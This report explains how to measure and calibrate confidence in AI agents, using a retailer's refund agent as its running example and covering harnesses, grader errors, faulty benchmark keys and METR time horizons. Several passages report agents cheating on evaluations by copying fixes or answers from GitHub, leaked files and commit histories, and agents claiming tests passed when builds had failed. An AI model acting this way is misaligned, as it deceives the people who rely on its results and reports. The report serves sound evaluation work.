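# Evidence for Calibrating Confidence in AI Agents

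## What confidence in an agent means and which indicators bear on it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as a database query or a payment, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes or the surrounding software stops it. A user can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may already have taken money out of an account. People who give work to agents therefore have to judge how far to rely on them and for which jobs. Several measurements can inform that judgement, but each covers only part of it.

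One example is a customer-service agent that does three jobs for an online retailer. It answers order queries such as "where is my parcel?", which only requires reading the database. It issues refunds that the returns policy plainly allows, which moves money. It also handles disputed refunds, where the customer says the parcel never came but the courier recorded it as delivered, so the agent must move or withhold money based on contested facts.

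### The parts of an agent and of a test

The retailer's agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is all the software around the model: its starting instructions, the tools it can call (look up an order, read the policy, pay a refund, pass the case to a person), the permissions on those tools, the memory it carries from step to step, and the rules for retrying and stopping. Many authors call the harness a "scaffold".

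To test the agent, the retailer needs tasks, such as handling a customer's request for a 40-euro refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a trial. The trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent took and observations it received during the run. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can be a program, a written rule, a person or another language model.

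A grader can look at the trajectory, at the state of the world afterwards, or at both. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says the flight is booked at the end of its run, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Its sample grader for a refund task looks at both. It checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the payment was at most 100, and that a confirmation went out within ten turns of conversation. A second language model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly and showed some sympathy. A run could refund the right amount and still fail because the agent never verified the customer's identity.

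### Why the score belongs to the whole system

If a vendor reports that an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the figure describes a model and a harness working together, so a buyer needs the figure for the harness they will run. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports results from two harnesses on a benchmark of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a plain harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 98.6% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the plain harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own features.

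Researchers disagree about how common such large effects are. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. Most evidence of this kind is weakened by coming from single runs, often under unequal conditions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a comparison in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

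Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness to measure how much its score varied, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. They tested seven models in three production coding harnesses, and no harness led consistently. On their larger task set, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller average effect from the harness. Across three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

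So for coding, at least with mature harnesses, the average effect is probably modest. But the retailer runs only one pairing of model and harness, and the effect there may differ from the average. The nearest evidence to its own work is *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking conduct rules on 156 cases for each pairing. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewing step and 82.1% in a harness where it could reach the policy only by searching for it. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no detectable difference between harnesses. The statistical test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so the evidence for such a difference is tentative. Still, it is relevant to the retailer, whose engineer may quickly decide whether to give the model the returns policy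 directly or put it behind a search tool.

An agent's permissions are also part of the system being measured. In early runs, Liu and Han left the agents with web access, and in 71% of runs with the DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Those runs measured the ability to look up an answer, so Liu and Han discarded them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If someone changes the prompt, the policy, the model or a tool, the affected parts need testing again.

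### Two meanings of "calibrate"

The word has one meaning in research on how people use machines and another in forecasting, and discussions of agents use both.

In research on automation, calibration applies to the person using the machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also call for functional specificity, meaning trust in particular functions of a machine rather than in the machine as a whole. A manager shows this kind of trust by letting the agent answer order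 queries alone but reading every disputed refund.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a general score cannot supply that kind of trust. They imagine two classifiers that are each right half the time. One errs at random, but the other errs in a pattern that a user can learn, so the user can rely on it in the cases where it tends to be right. They also argue that trust is always trust that a specific commitment will hold, and that people should state the commitment explicitly. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) connects their vocabulary with the older one by treating trust as warranted when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Warranted confidence is therefore a user's reliance on an agent to the extent that the evidence justifies it. A manager who relies on a good agent because its messages are polite has the right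 level of trust but lacks the evidence for it.

In forecasting, calibration is a property of the stated probabilities. Suppose the agent gives each run a probability of success, such as an 80% chance that a refund is correct. Its stated confidence is calibrated if 80% of the runs it marks as 80% likely to succeed do succeed.

Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. If an agent answers 990 of 1,000 order queries correctly but reports 70% confidence every time, its reports are off by 29 points, yet a manager who has seen the record can reasonably leave order queries to it. If it reports 40% confidence on disputed refunds and gets 40% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody should let it settle those disputes alone. Stated confidence is one piece of evidence among several for the user's judgement, and it is most useful when the manager can use it to pick which cases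 to check.

### The indicators and the question each answers

| Indicator | Question | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task class | How often does the agent succeed, and at what? | The share of correct results among order queries, plain refunds and disputed refunds, with a separate count for each |
| Consistency | Does it succeed every time? | Whether the cracked-kettle claim ends the same way on ten attempts |
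| Variance of the score | How far could the score move by chance? | Whether a rise from 88% to 91% after a change of prompt means anything |
| Calibration and discrimination of stated confidence | Do the agent's own reports show when it will fail? | Whether refunds marked 90% are right nine times in ten, and whether the wrong ones carry lower figures |
| Recoverability | Can anyone put a failure right? | Whether the retailer can get back a payment that went to the wrong customer, and at what cost |

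Consistency concerns an agent's results on single tasks, so a low variance in its total score does not establish it. The total can hold steady while the tasks that pass and fail change from run to run. When Liu and Han repeated an unchanged setup on 45 hard coding tasks, the number of passes never moved by more than three, yet at the median about six tasks (13%) switched between pass and fail. A retailer that watched only its weekly success rate would likewise see a stable agent, even though a customer who sent in the same claim twice might get two different outcomes.

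An agent can also have perfect consistency and a success rate of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, while a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If an engineer mistakenly revokes the agent's permission to pay refunds, every refund run fails, and the agent still scores 1 for consistency on refunds.

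Now give the permission back, and suppose the agent handles 1,000 contacts:

- 800 order queries, of which 760 succeed
- 150 plain refunds, of which 120 succeed
- 50 disputed refunds, of which 20 succeed

That makes 900 successes. If the agent reports 90% confidence on every contact, its reports are perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But the 100 failures have the same reported confidence as the 900 successes, so a manager with time to check 100 cases can't use the reports to choose which ones. The reports lack discrimination, which means ranking successes above failures. Their calibration also depends on the mix of contacts. The agent succeeds on only 40% of disputed refunds, so its reports there are 50 points too high, and if disputes make up a larger share of contacts after Christmas, the reports will no longer be calibrated overall.

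Most of these measures are older than language models. Measuring consistency and the severity of failures comes from safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues trace both to practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture, where an average success rate has never been enough to certify a system. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Pan and colleagues, who work in the same tradition, add recoverability for systems that act on the outside world. Calibration came from forecasting, where meteorologists wanted to know whether it rained on 80% of the days for which they had given an 80% chance of rain.

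The success rate comes mainly from software testing. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, runs a project's own test suite after each repair and counts the repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Software testers could usually run a test once and trust the result, because an ordinary program tends to do the same thing each time it is given the same input. An agent may act differently each time, so a single pass on the cracked kettle doesn't show how it will handle the same claim from the next customer.

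## What counts as a success and how graders get it wrong

All five indicators depend on the grader's verdicts, so grading mistakes distort them. Suppose the retailer's agent handles the cracked-kettle claim correctly every time, but the grader is a language model that randomly marks one in ten correct runs as a failure. The measured success rate is then about 90%, and the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.64, which is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², although the agent never varied. If the grader instead used a fixed answer key with the wrong refund amount, it would fail every run, and the agent would score zero for success and 1 for consistency, as with the revoked permission.

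### What each kind of grader misses

The usual grader for coding agents is a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. An incomplete repair passes if no test covers the missing part, and a correct repair fails if a test depends on a detail that isn't in the task description.

A common grader for agents that change records compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test with simulated airline passengers and shoppers, works this way. The comparison cannot detect a forbidden step that doesn't change the database. For example, if a retailer's agent opens a stranger's file to find out who signed for a parcel and then refunds the right customer, the final records are still correct. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model read the full transcript of each τ-bench run and look for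 breaches such as unauthorised changes or a missing identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach.

An agent's own report can be far from the actual outcome. In one example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them.

People can judge things that no test covers, but they also make mistakes, especially on long records. BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, yet *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors throughout a subset of it. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe grading long coding sessions by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In their small internal trials, a language model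 agreed with the human graders at least as often as the humans agreed with each other. They call those trials preliminary, so the evidence for using model judges on this kind of work is still limited.

*AgentLens* uses model judges alongside tests because a developer might refuse to merge a change that passes its tests, for example if it ignores an instruction or leaves the documentation half-written. Across 15 agents, scores on the formal checks correlated at 0.65 with the judges' scores for the end result and at 0.56 with their scores for following instructions. Agents that do well on tests therefore tend to do well with the judges, but a team could not infer one score from the other. The judges found Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's end result fit for purpose in 11 of 32 runs. Partial completion was the most common weakness, and in some final reports the agent claimed that tests had passed although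 build checks had failed.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench by hand. In one airline task, the answer key includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In one shop task, the key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. The instructions were also vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

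Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs each time.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

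GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so a buyer who chose by the original scores would have picked a different model. But the original gap between first and last was only six points, or three tasks out of 50, so the old ranking was weak evidence. The clearer instructions also made the tasks easier, so wrong answer keys don't explain all of GPT-5's rise.

Based on this audit, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty and used only the other 26 for their main results. On Princeton's *Benchmark* pages, the success rates of 13 agents run from 21% to 59% on all 50 tasks and from 32% to 83% on the 26 clean ones. Dropping tasks is a cruder remedy than correcting them, because the dropped tasks may also have been harder. Safety scores also improved for almost every agent on the clean set, but consistency did not reliably improve. The consistency result is what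 one would expect if an answer key is wrong in the same way on every run, since a correct agent then fails the task every time.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains faulty problems even though experts screened it. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That rate applies only to the problems o3 struggled with. The 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, not counting any faulty problems among the other 362.

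In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no agent could honestly score above about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact details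 of some problems. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the score alone doesn't show the net effect.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews examined the flagged tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

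*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure for broken tasks, but the two are compatible because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass. If all the broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 73% even on the lower count of broken tasks, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. Agents must therefore be passing some broken tasks, either because the tests are weak or because they get the answers in some other way. Copying is part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

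### Leaked answers and how to score cheating

Answers can also leak through the harness. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants, many of which require web browsing. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists three routes by which agents in the group's own harness could reach GAIA's answers:

- The correct answer sat in the same file as the question. The harness passed the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder that held the file.
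- The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, which told the agent what to search for.
- Copies of the answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

The group removed the answers from the files and the name from the paths, and blocked the common sites that host copies. It also found faults that had been lowering scores, such as missing software that made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A different harness had a cruder leak, where the file of worked demonstrations contained examples from the test. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page records that the group withdrew all results from that harness in December 2025.

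When testers catch an agent cheating, they still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by looking up the answer and fails 20. Its success rate is 80% if the lookups count as successes and 60% if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives 60 of 80, or 75%, but an agent probably cheats more often on tasks it can't otherwise solve, so leaving those runs out would make the test easier.

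On long tasks, the choice of how to count cheating can matter more than anything else in the measurement. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026 it gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was treated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

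For someone deciding whether to hand work to an agent, it makes most sense to count cheating as failure and report the number of cheating runs separately. The retailer wants to know whether the agent can settle a claim by permitted means. An agent that passes its test by closing a ticket without settling the claim would leave real customers waiting for their money.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

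An audit rarely removes every error, but the retailer can estimate what remains. Suppose 900 of the agent's 1,000 test runs actually succeed. The grader fails 10% of the good runs and passes 20% of the bad ones. It therefore passes 810 good runs and 20 bad ones, and the measured success rate is 83%.

Write p for the true success rate, m for the measured one, a for the share of good runs that the grader fails and b for the share of bad runs that it passes. Then

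m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and solving for p gives

p = (m − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.90.

In practice the manager doesn't know a and b, but she can still estimate the true success rate by checking some runs by hand. She draws 100 at random from the 830 passes and 100 from the 170 failures, and an experienced employee decides whether each run was really a success. On average, about 98 of the sampled passes and 53 of the sampled failures will be real successes. She then weights each proportion by its group's share of all runs: 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.53 = 0.90. The weights are needed because failures make up half of her sample but only 17% of all runs. Any mistakes the employee makes will carry over into the estimate.

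Drawing from both piles ensures that the sample contains enough failures. Jarmak describes a set of 1,000 items, of which only 20 have defects. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The rate at which a grader agrees with a person can mislead when reported alone. The retailer's grader grades 890 of the 1,000 runs correctly. A grader that passed every run would be correct on about 900 and would never catch a failure. A measure called kappa allows for agreement by chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In Jarmak's example, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items, but because both pass most items, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44.

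The manager also needs a separate check for each task class. If the agent truly succeeds on 40% of disputed refunds, a grader with the same error rates will report 48%. The grader understates the success rate by 7 points on tasks the agent does well and overstates it by 8 on disputed refunds, so a real gap of 50 points shrinks to 35. Disputed cases are probably also harder to grade, so the grader's error rates on them may be higher.

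### Why a faulty key makes an agent look overconfident

If the agent had reported 90% confidence on each of those 1,000 runs, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but against the measured rate of 83% it looks 7 points overconfident. A faulty answer key can distort the measured rate more. Suppose 10 of 50 tasks have keys that fail every correct run, and the agent is right on 90% of all the tasks and reports 90% confidence each time. It gets credit for 36 of the 40 sound tasks and none of the other 10. Its measured success rate is 72%, so it looks 18 points overconfident.

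Rabanser and colleagues give the same explanation for their own results. Calibration improved more than most other measures once they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. Their calibration score is 1 when stated confidence matches results exactly. Across the 13 agents on the leaderboards, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.74 on all 50 tasks and from 0.39 to 0.93 on the 26 clean ones. A faulty key can also hide underconfidence. If an agent was right on 90% of the 50 tasks but reported only 72% confidence, a key that marked 72% of the tasks correct would make it look perfectly calibrated. A manager who relied on that result would send far too many of the agent's correct refunds for checking.

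## Success rates by task class

Once the retailer has a grader it can trust, it must decide which runs to count together. A task class is a group of tasks that are hard for similar reasons, or in which mistakes are serious for similar reasons. The manager could divide the agent's work into order queries, plain refunds and disputed refunds, or in some other way, and her choice affects what she can learn from the success rates.

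### Choosing the classes

She could group the tasks in at least five ways:

| Basis | Easier or safer | Harder or riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | An order query that takes one minute | A dispute that takes 40 minutes |
| Domain | Late parcels | Customs charges |
| Tools | The order database alone | The database, the courier's portal and the payment system |
| Ambiguity of the request | "Refund my cracked kettle" | "Sort out my last order" |
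| Cost of an error | A wrong delivery date | 400 euros paid to the wrong person |

Unlike the other four, the cost of an error may have no effect on how often the agent succeeds. The agent could be as accurate with 400-euro refunds as with 10-euro ones. But the manager might accept one mistake in twenty only on small refunds, so she needs a separate success rate for large ones.

Success rates should differ between difficulty classes and be fairly even within each. Suppose the agent gets 225 of 250 plain refunds right, or 90%. If it succeeds on 190 of the 200 card purchases (95%) but only 35 of the 50 gift card purchases (70%), the class is too broad and the manager should split it. Her staff must also be able to tell which class a case belongs to before the agent starts on it. A class such as "claims that confuse the agent" would have a low success rate, but nobody could use it to decide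 which claims to withhold from the agent.

A class's average success rate doesn't show how much its tasks vary in difficulty. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical work at the US standards institute, compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on a given table problem than on a given logic puzzle, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. Someone using these models would therefore gain more from sorting the table problems by difficulty than from sorting the logic puzzles.

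People can be poor judges of which task classes are hard for an agent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty that the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models tested. The manager's staff may find foreign-currency refunds tedious and polite liars easy to spot, while the agent handles the refunds easily but has trouble spotting the liars. The manager can start from her staff's judgement but should check it against the agent's results.

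She also needs to count the cases in each class, including the successful ones. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents usually lack a denominator. Ten complaints about gift-card refunds could come from 20 refunds or from 2,000.

### How the task mix changes the overall rate

Suppose the retailer has improved its agent, which now succeeds on 98% of order queries, 90% of plain refunds and 60% of disputed refunds. The overall success rate is the average of the class rates, each weighted by its share of the work:

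overall rate = (share of order queries × 0.98) + (share of plain refunds × 0.90) + (share of disputes × 0.60)

| Mix (order queries / plain refunds / disputes) | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5, the retailer's usual traffic | 94.1% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 87.2% |
| Equal shares | 82.7% |

The agent is the same in every row. A vendor that tests it on equal numbers of each task would report a success rate of 82.7%, while the retailer would see 94.1% in its own logs. If disputes rise to a fifth of the traffic in January and plain refunds to two-fifths, the success rate in the logs will drop by seven points, although the agent has not got worse.

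The mix of tasks can even make a worse agent score higher overall. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 97% of order queries, 86% of plain refunds and 50% of disputes, all lower than the first agent's rates. If its vendor tests it on a mix of 90% order queries, 9% plain refunds and 1% disputes, its overall rate is 95.5%, higher than the first agent's 94.1%. A buyer can correct for this by asking both vendors for their rates by class and weighting them by each class's share of her own traffic.

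Reweighting is reliable only if the success rate within each class stays stable. If gift-card refunds rise from a fifth of plain refunds to half after Christmas, the success rate for plain refunds falls from 90% to 82.5%, and a forecast based on 90% will be too high.

The overall rate also doesn't show which tasks the failures come from. Out of 1,000 contacts in the usual mix, the agent fails on 14 order queries, 25 plain refunds and 20 disputes, so disputes account for about a third of the failures even though they are only 5% of the contacts.

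### Small classes and partial pooling

Splitting the work into classes leaves fewer runs in each, which makes each success rate less certain. If the retailer has tested 20 disputed refunds and the agent succeeded on 12, the measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If the manager splits the 20 into two kinds of dispute and the agent succeeds on six of the ten in each, both intervals widen to about 31% to 83%.

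The simplest way to narrow the interval is to run more tests. With 120 successes in 200 disputes, it narrows to about 53% to 67%. Disputes make up 5% of traffic, so the retailer would need 4,000 ordinary contacts to collect 200 of them. It therefore makes sense to test extra disputes on purpose, then weight the class by its real share of traffic when calculating the overall success rate.

Where more runs are too expensive, a statistical model can use data from similar classes, an approach called partial pooling. It is a compromise between estimating each class separately, which gives wide intervals, and combining all the classes, which hides their differences. A hierarchical model assumes that the classes' true success rates cluster around a common average. It estimates that average and the spread around it, then pulls each class's measured rate towards the average, more strongly for classes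 with fewer runs.

For example, suppose the retailer sorts disputes into ten kinds, such as empty boxes, wrong items and parcels left with a neighbour. The agent succeeds on 60% of disputes on average, and the true rates of the ten kinds have a standard deviation of about 11 points. In the simplest model of this sort, that knowledge counts as much as 20 extra runs with 12 successes, which the model adds to each kind:

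estimate = (successes + 12) / (runs + 20)

If the agent settled 2 of 5 empty-box claims correctly, the estimate is 14/25, or 56%. If it settled 40 of 100 correctly, the estimate is 52/120, or 43%. The measured rate is 40% in both cases, but five runs are weak evidence that empty boxes are unusually hard.

The model assumes that, before seeing the results, the manager has no reason to expect one kind to be harder than another. If one kind consists of claims by organised fraudsters and the agent settles 1 of 5 correctly, the formula gives 52%, which could be dangerously optimistic. She should either leave fraud out of the pool or add a variable marking it as different. For the same reason, she should not pool disputes with order queries just because she has plenty of order queries.

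*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to AI benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The manager wants generalised accuracy, since she cares more about next month's disputes than the 20 in her test. The paper uses a generalised linear mixed model, which gives each question its own difficulty and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On three question-and-answer benchmarks, the model gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, only some of which an evaluator can check. The gain may also differ for agents, whose tasks are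 fewer and more varied than benchmark questions.

### METR's time horizons

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing them all. On the benchmark's 106 office tasks, which agents perform through a web browser, average scores fell from 65% on tasks with six checkpoints or fewer to 27% on tasks with 18 or more.

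METR has done the most to quantify task length. It fits a curve of success against the time a person needs for a task, rather than sorting tasks into short and long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives further details from a reanalysis of the data.

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used through the first half of 2026 has 228.
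2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's value.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
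5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

If p is the chance of success and t the length of the task, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β measures how quickly the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

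Two horizons are enough to calculate the slope, β. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), which is 3.42 doublings longer. Over that range, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their natural logarithm falls from 1.386 to 0. β is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

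### Why the curve cannot be read out to 99%

The formula also gives task lengths for higher success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, these are about 7 minutes at 90%, just under 2 minutes at 95% and 7 seconds at 99%. The last figure doesn't show that the agent is 99% reliable on seven-second tasks and on nothing longer.

Small errors in the slope change the result a lot. If the 80% horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would rise from 7 seconds to 25 seconds. Faulty tasks also matter more at 99%, because no agent can reach that success rate if even 2% of the short tasks are impossible. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, and adds that it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to time reliably with humans.

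The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian replaced its straight line with a flexible one shared by all the agents, which predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. The extrapolation from 27 minutes down to 7 seconds covers almost all of that flat range, so shortening a task from 20 minutes to 5 may help the agent much less than the formula predicts.

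An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶).

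### The latest horizons and what they leave out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. About a year later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long they take people. Opus 4.6 also passes most of the suite, so there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

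In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

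That fits the finding in METR's original study that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That conclusion is too strong for well-specified software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes a human predicts its difficulty well overall. But a disputed refund involves a customer who argues back and a payment that may be hard to recover, so a 12-hour horizon on software gives the retailer no reason to expect an agent to succeed on a 40-minute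 dispute.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from two companies to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for a skilled person new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The multiples are also rough because the benchmark figures are projections from a general capability index, but differences in timing alone would not account for the gap.

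OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task can matter more than its length. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By kind of work, the estimates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates from the same data of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some kinds of work may take longer than others, so the effects of kind and length could overlap. Even so, a researcher who knew only the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks would rely on the agent too little for monitoring and too much for serving code.

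### When the better agent depends on the task

The difference in performance between two agents often changes with the task, which statisticians call an interaction. A buyer who chooses by overall score may therefore not get the better agent for a particular task. *SaaS-Bench* gives an example across six kinds of office work, using scores that include partial credit for each checkpoint, weighted by importance.

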